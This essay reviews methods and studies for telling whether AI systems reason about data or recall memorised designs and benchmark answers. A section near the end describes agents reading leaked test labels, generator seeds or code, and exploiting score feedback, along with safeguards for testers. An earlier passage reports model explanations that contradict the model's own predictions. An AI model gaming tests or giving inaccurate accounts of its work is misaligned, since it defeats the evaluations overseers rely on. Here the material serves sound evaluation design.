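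Equal scores for one baseline don't guarantee equal difficulty for other methods, so it helps to use several baselines. Suppose the AI system's score drops 13 points. If a random forest, a linear model and a nearest-neighbour rule all lose about 8 points, the correction is fairly credible. If they lose 2, 8 and 15, the part of the drop left for familiarity could be anything from 11 points to −2, which is too wide a range for the tester to conclude much.

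*ConStat* (2024) replaces the assumption of equal drops with a curve fitted to many reference models' scores on two benchmarks. The curve predicts a model's score on the first benchmark from its score on the second. A model counts as contaminated if it beats this prediction by more than a chosen margin. Contaminated reference models make the test more likely to miss contamination and less likely to report it falsely.

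Language models are also awkward baselines because few finished training before the benchmarks were released. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 12 models on 11 benchmarks and found that, for nine of the benchmarks, no model's training ended before the benchmark's release. Adding more models didn't help, because the few old ones were also weak. On GSM8K, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged it. A forest trained from scratch avoids this problem. Its default settings may reflect years of use on public datasets, which would make the correction slightly too large, but this seems minor.

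The closest match for a familiar task is a disguised version of the same task. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) tested three language models on five standard test functions, first in their plain form and then with the inputs remapped and the outputs rescaled. The distance to the optimum tended to fall by several orders of magnitude around when a model recalled the name of a plain function, but it fell much more slowly on the disguised versions. Remapping the inputs may also make a function harder to search, so a conventional optimiser should still be run on both versions to check for a difference in difficulty.

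### Scoring against the ceiling

The recovered share, used earlier to score blind guesses, also works for designs on generated data. The Bayes rate, which is the ceiling on accuracy, replaces the best known score, and the accuracy of guessing can replace the average. Suppose a system scores 95% on a task with a ceiling of 99% and 80% on one with a ceiling of 83.1%, and guessing gives 50% on both. Its score falls by 15 points, but its recovered share is 45/49, or 92%, on the first task and 30/33.1, or 91%, on the second. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lower ceiling. Real datasets have no known ceiling, so a tester who wants this comparison has to generate the familiar-looking task as well.

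The tester can also measure how far a design falls below the ceiling without relying on the labels, which are partly random. The best rule gives the probability of each label for every row. A design loses nothing where it agrees with the best rule. Where it disagrees, its expected loss is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the best rule's choice. This loss is small when *p* is close to 0.5. If a design disagrees on 10% of the rows and *p* is 0.6 on all of them, it loses 10% of 0.2, or 2 percentage points of accuracy.

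### How far a small test set can mislead

If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent test rows has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a system's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 rows has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so any score between 84% and 96% would be unsurprising. With 10,000 rows, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. A generator can easily produce the extra rows.

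A difference of gaps is noisier than a single gap because it combines four scores. In the example above, with 100 test rows for each score and independent errors, its standard error is about 7 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 rows for each score, the standard error is 2.3 points. Scoring the system and the baseline on the same rows usually reduces it further.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes a case where the noise matters. Claude Opus 5 read small tables and wrote out every weight of a neural network. It could not run code or see how the network performed. A script recorded a digital fingerprint of each network before scoring, so nobody could revise one unnoticed.

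One of the tables contains two overlapping groups with four features, and its Bayes rate, the accuracy of the best possible rule, is exactly 90%. With 100 training rows and 100 test rows, Opus 5's network scored 88% and logistic regression scored 94%. Garrido Merchán rightly attributes the 94% to luck. On 100 test rows, the best possible rule would get at least 94 right about 12% of the time and at most 88 right about 30% of the time, so neither score is unusual for a model as accurate as that rule.

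The two models classified the same rows, so the 6-point difference between them needs a separate test that uses only the rows exactly one model got right. If there were six such rows and logistic regression got all of them right, the probability of a split this uneven by chance would be about 3%. If there were 14 and it got ten right, the difference in score would be the same, but the probability would be 18%. A tester should therefore keep the predictions for every row as well as the totals.

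Perfect scores call for the same caution. On a parity task with 120 test rows, Opus 5's network got every row right, although the best possible rule has an expected accuracy of 98.8%. That rule would get all 120 rows right about 23% of the time.

Anyone who compares many scores will also find some differences by chance. Garrido Merchán compared Opus 5 with Grok 4.7 on 24 combinations of task and network type. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one false difference. Before correction, four differences favoured Opus 5 and four favoured Grok. After a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, one difference still favoured Opus 5 and two favoured Grok.

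### Runs, training seeds and datasets

Adding test rows removes only one source of chance. An AI system may propose a different design on another run. The same design may reach a different accuracy when trained from different random starting weights. With a different seed, the generator will produce a different dataset, which may be easier.

An agent's score can differ widely between runs even if nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a set of programming tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement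 takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

Repeating runs on one dataset does nothing about the differences between datasets. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points between datasets, 3 between runs of the system and 1 between training seeds. Thirty runs on a single dataset give an average with a standard error of

√(4² + (3² + 1²)/30) ≈ 4.0 points

as an estimate for datasets of that kind. One run on each of 30 datasets gives

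√((4² + 3² + 1²)/30) ≈ 0.9 points.

The number of training runs is the same, but the second plan is more than four times as precise.

The tables a test needs depend on the claim. Repeated runs on one table are enough to show that a system can find the interaction in that table. A claim about tables with three-way interactions requires many tables from the generator, with different columns and seeds. To claim that the system fits its designs to data in general, the tester also has to vary the kind of structure, and the number of structures then limits the evidence. Ten thousand test rows from one table are still evidence from only one table. Garrido Merchán's study has only one table for each kind of problem, so its parity result is weak evidence of how often Opus 5 would solve such problems.

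### Predicting how well an algorithm will do

In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) tested whether language models could predict how well causal discovery algorithms perform. These algorithms try to work out from a table which variables influence which others, and they output a network with a node for each variable. The language models did worse on synthetic data than on known data, from which the researchers inferred memorisation.

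The researchers ran four algorithms (PC, FCI, LiNGAM and NOTEARS) on 13 datasets, 100 times each on resampled data. Nine datasets came from networks long used in the field, and the other four came from random networks with 12, 30, 50 and 60 nodes. The researchers then gave eight language models the name of each dataset, its size and the name of the algorithm, and asked for a likely range for each of four performance measures. They worded the question three ways and averaged the ranges.

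A prediction counted as correct if its range contained the algorithm's true average. The models were correct in 15.9% of 1,664 cases, with 17.7% correct on the known networks and 11.7% on the synthetic ones. Ranges drawn at random were correct 36.5% of the time, more often than seven of the eight models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than random, at 39.4%, and it was correct more often on the synthetic networks (47%) than on the known ones (36%).

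Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve published figures and do not reason about the algorithms. The failure to predict is clear enough, but the evidence for memorisation is much weaker, mainly because the synthetic networks are larger, with an average of 38 nodes compared with 21 for the known ones. Coverage fell from 20.3% to 6.2% between the smallest and the largest synthetic network. None of the synthetic networks could have been in the training text, so memory of a particular network can't explain this fall, which is more than twice the 6-point gap between known and synthetic data.

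Three of the synthetic networks have a known counterpart of similar size. The table also gives the average distance between different models' predictions. This distance is larger on synthetic data, which the researchers take as a further sign of memorisation.

| Known network | Coverage | Distance | Synthetic network | Coverage | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs, 11 nodes | 16.4% | 4.6 | 12 nodes | 20.3% | 4.5 |
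| Insurance, 27 nodes | 18.8% | 18.0 | 30 nodes | 13.3% | 16.8 |
| Hepar2, 70 nodes | 10.9% | 59.1 | 60 nodes | 6.2% | 68.3 |

The distance between predictions depends mostly on the size of the network. One of the four measures counts wrong connections, so both the counts and the disagreements between predictions grow with the network. The researchers also cite the width of the predicted ranges, which grows with the network too.

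Coverage still looks somewhat lower on the synthetic networks, including the 50-node one, which has no close counterpart and reached only 7.0%. A linear adjustment for the number of nodes across all 13 datasets reduces the gap from 6.0 points to about 3.3, with a standard error of 2.2, which is compatible with either some memorisation or none. Even the unadjusted gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points if each dataset counts as one observation. The study is smaller than its 1,664 comparisons suggest, because only four datasets were new.

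The researchers explain Claude's result by looking at each algorithm separately. Claude did better on synthetic data for three algorithms and worse for LiNGAM, which they say has the largest published literature. However, Claude's LiNGAM score fell from 17 correct ranges out of 36 to 5 out of 16, and three more correct ranges on the synthetic data would have removed the drop. Memorisation would also lead us to expect lower scores on synthetic data for the other three algorithms, but Claude's scores rose.

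LiNGAM's results on synthetic data also have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve published scores. On the 12-node network, the models expected about 75% to 90% of the connections LiNGAM found to be right, but only 26% were. LiNGAM works only if the random part of the data does not follow a normal distribution, and the prompts did not specify the distribution. If it was normal, a model that knew the algorithm but not the data would have overestimated LiNGAM's accuracy.

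The random baseline could have helped to separate difficulty from familiarity, but the researchers report only its overall coverage, which probably differs between the two groups. If both ends of a range are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the range contains a true value of 0.5 half the time, but a value of 0.05 only 9.5% of the time. An algorithm that does very badly on large networks is therefore harder to cover by chance. The comparison also favours wide ranges, because a model that always answered "0 to 1" would always be right. The models' loss to random ranges mostly shows that they were overconfident.

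### Tables from before and after the cutoff

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents on GPT-4o and compared it with three automated machine-learning programs, baselines that learn only from the training rows. They used five well-known tables, such as Adult and Titanic, and six that the researchers describe as released after the model's training ended. The agents read each row, along with similar training rows in some versions, and predicted its class directly instead of designing a model.

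The researchers report that the agents matched or beat the automated programs on the old tables and fell behind on the new ones. Their results let us calculate how much the gap between agents and programs changed from the old tables to the new. The table below shows the average scores of the agents that received similar rows and of AutoGluon, one of the automated programs. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

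| | Five old tables | Six new tables | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.915 | 0.796 | 0.119 |
| AutoGluon | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.020 |
| Agents' lead | 0.020 | −0.079 | 0.099 |

AutoGluon's scores fell only a little, so the new tables were not much harder for a method that learns from rows. That leaves about 0.10 of the agents' drop to attribute to familiarity, with a standard error of about 0.04 across tables. This estimate uses single runs for the agents' scores on the new tables. With the five-run averages, which the researchers also report, it is 0.087. On a table about postpartum depression, for example, the single run scored 0.809 and the five-run average was 0.886.

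This is better evidence of an effect than the causal discovery study offers, but the effect may not be memorisation. The old tables may have labels that are easier to guess from the column names. Without any training rows, the agents scored 0.95 on a new table of rental properties, presumably because anyone can guess that a house with more bedrooms in a richer area costs more, but only 0.53 on the postpartum table. Comparing the agents with AutoGluon cannot separate memorisation from general knowledge, because AutoGluon has neither a memory of the tables nor any background knowledge of medicine or house prices.

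The Adult results point more directly to memory. With only a few examples, the agents classified 96.0% of the rows correctly, compared with 84.3% for AutoGluon, which had the full training set. General knowledge about incomes is unlikely to produce a lead of nearly 12 points over a well-trained model. Bordt and colleagues' tests, described earlier, had already shown that language models could continue this table word for word.

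GPT-4o may have seen some of the new tables. The researchers cite two of the six, including the postpartum one, as datasets from 2023. If GPT-4o had seen them, its scores there would be too high and the true effect of familiarity would be larger than the measured one. On another new table, about students' use of AI tools, every method scored close to 0.5, so including it dilutes the average without helping to measure that effect.

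### Whether the design suits the data it was made for

A tester who has two versions of a task with different structures can measure the fit between designs and data directly, by training each submitted design on both. Suppose the accuracies in per cent are:

| | Data A | Data B |
|---|---|---|
| Design submitted for A | 94 | 52 |
| Design submitted for B | 70 | 92 |

The designs average 93% on their own data and 61% on each other's, an advantage of 32 points. Both averages contain one score from each dataset and one from each design. A harder dataset therefore lowers both equally, and a generally better design raises both equally, so the tester needs no separate correction for difficulty. The advantage is zero for a system that submits the same design twice, zero on average for one that changes its design at random, and negative for one that changes it in the wrong direction.

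Garrido Merchán's study contains a simpler measure of the same kind. The models had to supply the weights for a network with a hidden layer, which a linear problem does not need. A model could neutralise the layer by choosing weights that reproduced its own linear rule. Five of the 12 tasks were best solved by a linear rule. Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 neutralised the hidden layer on those five and used it on the other seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 neutralised it on seven tasks, including two nonlinear ones in which the classes form a ball inside a shell and a pair of spirals, and used it on one of the linear tasks.

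Making the same choice every time would have matched at most seven of the 12 tasks, and coin tosses would match all 12 once in 4,096 attempts, so the choice evidently depended on the data. The result for Grok is more reliable than the one for Opus 5, because Opus 5 had also written the program that generated the synthetic tasks and had information about the kinds of problem it contained, while Grok had no access to any files.

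The measure also helps a tester distinguish a poor choice of design from poor weights, which accuracy alone can't do. On the spirals, Opus 5 was right to use the hidden layer but wrote poor weights for it, a step that ordinary training would have handled. Its network scored 57.5%, below its own linear rule at 61.7%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model had failed to adapt.

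### Naming the informative columns

The tester can ask the system which columns matter and compare the answer with the generator's list. The tester has to fix how many columns the system names, since a system that names all of them never misses one. In the weighted-sum task, four of 64 columns are informative. Someone who picks four at random gets an average of 0.25 columns right and has a 1 in 635,376 chance of getting all four.

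A system's written explanation of which columns matter doesn't prove that the submitted model uses them. To check, the tester can shuffle one column across the test rows and measure how far accuracy falls. If shuffling a column that the system called essential doesn't change accuracy, the explanation doesn't match the model. This check also works when the system gives no explanation. It can miss a column that has an exact copy elsewhere in the table, because the model may rely on the copy.

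### Similarity to known designs

Khalid and colleagues compared the text of the programs to keep their language model from producing the same networks repeatedly. Their filter splits each program into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and collects every run of ten consecutive tokens. The similarity of two programs is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs found in either one. The filter rejects a new program if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds about 0.9. With the filter, 455 new networks entered the training data, compared with about 220 distinct ones without it.

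The filter is useful for removing near-copies but measures novelty poorly. A program of 500 tokens contains 491 runs of ten. Changing one token in the middle alters ten of them, so the similarity is 481/501, or 0.96. Three such changes, spaced well apart, lower it to 0.88. Renaming a variable that appears in three places can therefore make an identical network pass as new, while a single edit that changes how the network works may not be enough for it to pass. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that programs with the same function may count as different, and programs with different functions as the same.

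Comparing the layers and their connections is more reliable. Comparing the trained models' predictions on the same inputs is more reliable still, though two accurate models may agree even if their designs are quite different. Similarity is more useful for measuring how designs change between datasets than for testing recall. The tester runs the system several times on each of two tables with different structures, then computes the similarity of designs within and between the two groups. If designs for the same table differ as much as designs for different tables, the variation is not evidence that the system responded to the data.

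## What the test cannot rule out

A system may choose the right design for several generated tables and beat every comparison run while still relying mostly on memory. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to how it chooses designs. Careful testing reduces the risk of misinterpreting either result but can't eliminate it.

### A remembered routine

A system that always drops weak columns and then trains boosted trees will do well on many tables from make_classification without adapting to any of them. This is easy to spot because the submitted programs are nearly identical. The four-task family also reveals it, since trees do badly on most of that family's tables.

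A longer memorised routine is harder to detect. For example, a system may have memorised the advice to train ten standard models, compare them by cross-validation and keep the best. It would keep a linear model on the weighted-sum table, and on the points table it might keep a model based on products of two columns and reach about 86%. Its designs change sensibly with the data, so it satisfies the behavioural definition of reasoning even though it follows the same steps each time. An automated machine-learning program also follows these steps, so including one in the comparison runs measures the accuracy the routine reaches by itself. A system that gets closer than this program to the 96% ceiling on the points table has done something more, but it may only have tried a longer list of models.

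Some people would call recombining known solutions a skill. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer hardware design, found that most improvements came from combining known human designs and lightly tuning them. According to the paper, this is not always a failure, because good architecture often reuses known ideas in the right place. The paper describes only one case in which an agent departed from known designs. The agent had to decide which item a cache, a small fast memory, should discard when full. A common policy discards the item unused for longest. The agent's program instead scrambled several addresses into a number and discarded the item with the highest number, which is close to choosing at random. This performed worse than a standard policy used well.

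The opposing view is that this kind of know-how fails where no recipe exists. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes machine-learning agents as often favouring familiar methods, such as the scikit-learn library for tables, over better-suited ones. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that two agents repeatedly failed to load the data for specialised tasks in cell biology. On a task from a database programming contest, agents needed detailed instructions and a working baseline, and their programs still ran too slowly and scored below that baseline. However, these failures are weak evidence about design, because an agent that can't load a file never gets to choose a model.

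The two sides disagree mainly about how often useful work will require something that no recipe covers. A tester can at least measure recall and reasoning separately by including tasks on which every standard model falls short. For example, the class could depend on which of two short patterns comes first in each row of data. Convolution finds both patterns, but ordinary pooling discards their order, so the system has to change the pooling step. Even then, the system may remember a paper with the same modification, because the literature is so large.

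### New tables from a familiar generator

Although the rows are new, make_classification generates a known kind of problem. Its code is public, so a system that recognises its output can guess that the tester kept the default settings.

This matters more now that developers train models on generated problems. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) present a suite of generators for planning, logic, grammars, causal reasoning and equations. They released ten million examples for pretraining and one million for later training, and describe the suite as "immune to benchmark contamination" because every instance is new. This holds for individual answers, but a model trained on millions of these problems has learned to recognise them and apply the methods that solve them, so a new instance no longer shows how it handles an unfamiliar problem. The researchers note a related risk,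 that training on a single planning puzzle does not carry over even to slight variations, so their generator also randomises the rules of the planning problems.

Their suite does not contain design tasks, but other training data does. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn existing machine-learning tasks into new ones with a hidden rule and added noise. In one, the severity of road damage in an invented street image depends on the image's blur and its share of edge pixels. Each task has only 50 to 200 training examples, which cuts the average time to run a program from nearly 200 seconds to under 15 and makes reinforcement learning practical. On a smaller version of MLE-bench, models trained this way had a medal rate 20% to 67% higher, in relative terms, than models trained only to imitate examples.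 *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates training tasks from real public datasets, and *MachineLearningLM* (2025) trains a language model on millions of synthetic tables.

A model that had practised on something like the four-task family would only have to tell four known kinds of table apart, which takes a few lines of code. It would still be using evidence, but only to choose from a short list of answers it already knew.

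Practice also helps with tasks that are merely similar. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained an agent on generated tasks with hidden mechanisms. Its average score rose by 0.56 on new tasks from the families it had practised and by 0.63 on unseen families of optimisation problems. The gains were smaller on families that changed the structure of the decisions (0.24) or restricted the agent's experiments (0.16). In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of generated puzzles, training on some tasks in a category improved results on a held-out task from the same category. But training on one kind of visual task can also teach a default strategy that is wrong for another, according to *Gym-V* (2026).

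These gains may reflect real skill, but scores from a single generator cannot separate skill from familiarity. Changing the generator's settings between training and testing gives a partial check. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained models on puzzles with either small or large grids. After training on small grids, one model scored 44.2 points lower on large grids than on small ones. After training on large grids, it scored 13.6 points lower on small grids than on large ones. The paper describes its results as consistent with fitting to the training distribution, but adds that right and wrong answers alone cannot show that abstract reasoning is absent.

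A stronger precaution is to keep a whole kind of structure private. The tester can write a new label rule, use it only after the model's training has ended, and compare the results with those from similarly difficult tables that follow public rules. An outside tester still can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on something close to the private rule.

### Generators written by a language model

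Inventing new structures by hand is slow, so a tester may want a language model to do it. Zhu and Ler (2026), in *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-learning-Based Algorithm Selection*, used one to create regression datasets. They wanted datasets on which a nearest-neighbour method and linear regression would reach particular scores, and divided the possible pairs of scores into a 7 × 7 grid. For each cell, the language model wrote a generator, a program measured the two scores on its output, and the model revised the generator if the scores missed the target. After 1,729 attempts, Zhu and Ler had 484 accepted datasets.

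The datasets used a narrow range of mechanisms. The model mostly varied how curved the relationship was, which weakens linear regression, and how many irrelevant columns the table had, which weakens the nearest-neighbour method. Half of the generators used a sine function, while under 2% used tools for richer structures, such as conditional rules or linear algebra. None included a medical, financial or other real-world setting. Zhu and Ler sorted the datasets into ten families of mechanism, but 76 datasets fit none of them.

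The prompt partly explains this lack of variety. The model could use only NumPy, a basic numerical library, and had to control exactly the two scores that those two kinds of change affect. The prompt also included advice to make the smallest effective change when an attempt missed. A prompt for unusual structures might have produced more variety. Even so, the 484 generated datasets are clearly not 484 independent tests of whether a system can handle a new structure.

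The tested system may also tend to produce the same structures as the model that wrote the generators. To check, the tester can give it the same request for generators and see how often it proposes the structures in the test. Leaving out the structures it proposes often helps, though the system may still recognise one that it rarely proposes.

### Failures with other causes

When a system classifies rows directly from a prompt, adding noise columns may lower its score because the table is wider, not because the system cannot select useful features. Garnelo and Czarnecki, whose missing-class test detects memorised labels, gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole training and test tables as text and had it answer in one pass, without tools. They multiplied the features by random matrices, which changes the number of columns but roughly preserves the information. As the number of columns increased, the eight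 conventional classifiers did about as well as before or better, and only the language model got worse. From about 16 columns, it did no better than naming the most common class on most of the 11 datasets.

Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference. When the researchers included the label itself as a column, the model copied it almost perfectly from among as many as 60 others, so it could read a wide table. They also spread synthetic tasks with two underlying dimensions over up to 64 columns and saw the same decline, so the wider real tables were probably not just harder in some other way. In two dimensions, the model's predictions matched those of a nearest-neighbour rule in 91% of cases. Actual nearest-neighbour classifiers held up on the same tables, so the harm that noise columns do to such rules cannot account for the decline.

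Garnelo and Czarnecki mixed existing features rather than adding noise columns, so applying their result to noise columns is an extrapolation. The copied label suggests that one very informative column would still stand out. Several weakly informative columns among many useless ones may not, and a model that fails in that case may be bad at combining numbers without tools but good at choosing a method.

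The researchers deliberately excluded systems that write code. There is little reason to expect the same collapse in those systems, because the program does the arithmetic and can fit a model to 500 columns as readily as to five. The problem could return whenever a system reads the numbers itself. A table with 64 columns has 2,016 pairwise correlations, and a system that prints them all and looks for a pattern may miss one that a short search would find. The tester can run the task with and without code. If the rule is linear, the tester can also spread the informative features over more columns. A linear model will still suit the data, so a system that does worse probably has trouble with the width of the table.

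The fault may also lie in the generator or the scoring program. In a second paper on their suite, also called *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in *REASONING GYM* and in nine generators from another collection, SynLogic. One scoring program gave full marks to any non-blank answer. One generator could print constraints that contradicted its stored solution, so a system that solved the problem correctly would fail.

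As part of the audit, the researchers gave easy problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and examined every case where it lost marks. This finds wrong answer keys but not overly generous scoring, so they also had models review the source code. For a design task, two trial submissions catch the worst faults. Random predictions should score at chance, and the best known design should score near the ceiling. Both checks can miss rare errors, and Lacombe and colleagues concede that a small share of their problems may be wrong despite checks by external solvers.

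### What a generated table leaves out

Generated tables are usually tidier than real ones, but a tester can add some of the mess. *TabFM* (2026) presents a model for tables trained entirely on synthetic data. The generator for that data varies table size, the share of categorical columns, missing entries, label noise and class balance.

It is easier to add details such as missing values to a synthetic dataset than to give them the significance they have in real data. If a program deletes values at random, the gaps carry no information. In a hospital record, a missing test result may mean that the doctor saw no reason to order the test, which is evidence about the patient's condition. A tester can imitate this by making values more likely to be missing in one class, but only if they have thought of the pattern.

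Real data also changes after a model goes into use, a problem known as drift. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, a 2026 paper on predicting machine faults, objects that competition-style benchmarks, which score predictions on fixed splits of the data, do not test whether the finished program keeps working on unseen machines. A generated test has the same gap if its training and test rows come from identical settings.

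In the Gaussian task, the best rule adds up five informative features and is right 86.8% of the time. Suppose one of the five is a sensor that sticks at 3 after training. The rule is then right for 99.4% of rows labelled +1 but only 30.9% of rows labelled −1, so its accuracy falls to about 65%. A program that detected the stuck sensor and switched to the other four features would reach 84.1%, but the two programs would score the same on the ordinary test.

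Even in a test with drift and missing values, the system starts with a clear goal and a finished table. Much of the work in a real project comes before that, and *SemPipes* calls it an open question how well current agents work outside Kaggle-style prediction. The direct way to check whether passing the test predicts performance on real projects is to run several systems on both and compare the rankings, much as Poli and colleagues did for architectures. This needs a fair number of systems, because with only eight, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

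### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent that can run code may find the answer without working it out. The generator's program, its seed or the test labels may be in a folder that the agent can read, or a log file may reveal them. This can happen by accident, for example when the agent runs a program that loads every file in a folder, including the labels.

In Zhou and colleagues' training tasks, the description lists the files the agent may use and leaves out the hidden answers. Keeping the answers and the generator on a separate machine is safer still. A tester who uses a public generator should also choose a long random seed, because anyone with the code could guess a simple seed and recreate the table.

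A partial leak can go unnoticed because the score stays below the Bayes rate. In the Gaussian task, a system with a true accuracy of 80% that had access to a tenth of the test labels would score 82%, still well below that rate.

The best protection is to generate new test rows from a new seed after the agent has submitted its program, which makes any leaked labels for the old rows useless. This also removes a smaller leak through feedback. If an agent tries 20 equally good designs and sees each one's score on the same 1,000 test rows, luck alone can raise the best score by up to 2 points. New rows do not help if the agent has read the generator's code, because it then knows the structure and can choose the right design. To detect this, the tester has to check the record of what the agent opened.

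Agents also write programs that let information from the test data into training, and *SemPipes* reports several such pipelines. This can happen when a program computes column averages over all rows, including the test rows, before training. Running the finished program on new rows one at a time removes the advantage this gives.

### Reasoning that depends on recall

Reasoning also uses recalled knowledge. A system that finds the link between the two halves of the points table and then applies one function to every point has used evidence, but it also had to know or invent a network that works this way. A system can recognise a problem and still reason about it, as with the Ackley function. The test can show that evidence changed the design, but not how much of the design came from memory.

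Asking the system how it reached its answers is not a reliable way to find out whether it reasoned or recalled a known solution. Garnelo and Czarnecki had a model explain the rule behind its predictions on 20 simple tasks with two columns. The explanation did not match the data on 14 of the tasks, including four where the predictions were largely right.

Researchers have therefore looked inside models for the difference between reasoning and recall. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated exam questions on a scale from 0 (needs memory) to 1 (needs reasoning). The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each question, just before the model answered, and subtracted the average for memory questions from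 the average for reasoning questions. The result is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. A question's position along this direction correlated with GPT-4o's rating at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

Ratings of questions don't show how a model answers them, so the direction might only reflect what the questions look like. To test whether the direction affects the answers, the researchers shifted the models' activity along it. Shifting Gemma 2 9B toward reasoning raised its accuracy on the reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but on GSM8K only from 61.9% to 63.5%. Mistral gained at most 1.1 points on any reasoning test. Shifting the models away from reasoning hurt performance more on GSM-Symbolic, which gives GSM8K questions new names and numbers, than on the original questions. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly remembered the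 originals.

Among 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose internal position contradicted GPT-4o's rating, shifting the position corrected 21% of the answers. This result is weaker than it looks, because any disturbance that changed these wrong answers would probably have corrected some.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, switched off parts of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the parts they associated with recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts they associated with reasoning lowered accuracy by 14% on reasoning questions and 3% on recall questions. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so these effects amount to a handful of answers. One of the reasoning examples tells the model that Paris is in France and France is in Europe,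 then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could easily answer from memory. The paper also places recall in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones, yet two of the three layers it consistently identifies with reasoning are layers 1 and 2.

Internal evidence would be most useful where behaviour is ambiguous, as when models proposed Fourier neural operators for the Darcy Flow task. The tester would first have to calibrate an internal measure on pairs of generated tasks, where behaviour shows whether the design followed the data. If the measure could then predict which runs adapted on new pairs, the tester could trust it somewhat on the ambiguous task.

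Measuring a model's internal activity is unlikely to separate reasoning from recall cleanly. Hong and colleagues found a gradual scale between the two, with programming problems near the middle, and design tasks consist largely of programming. An agent may also recall an architecture in one step and test it in the next, over thousands of words of text and code, so a single reading taken before it starts to answer would miss most of the process. A more basic problem is that outside testers usually cannot see the internal activity of the leading commercial models.
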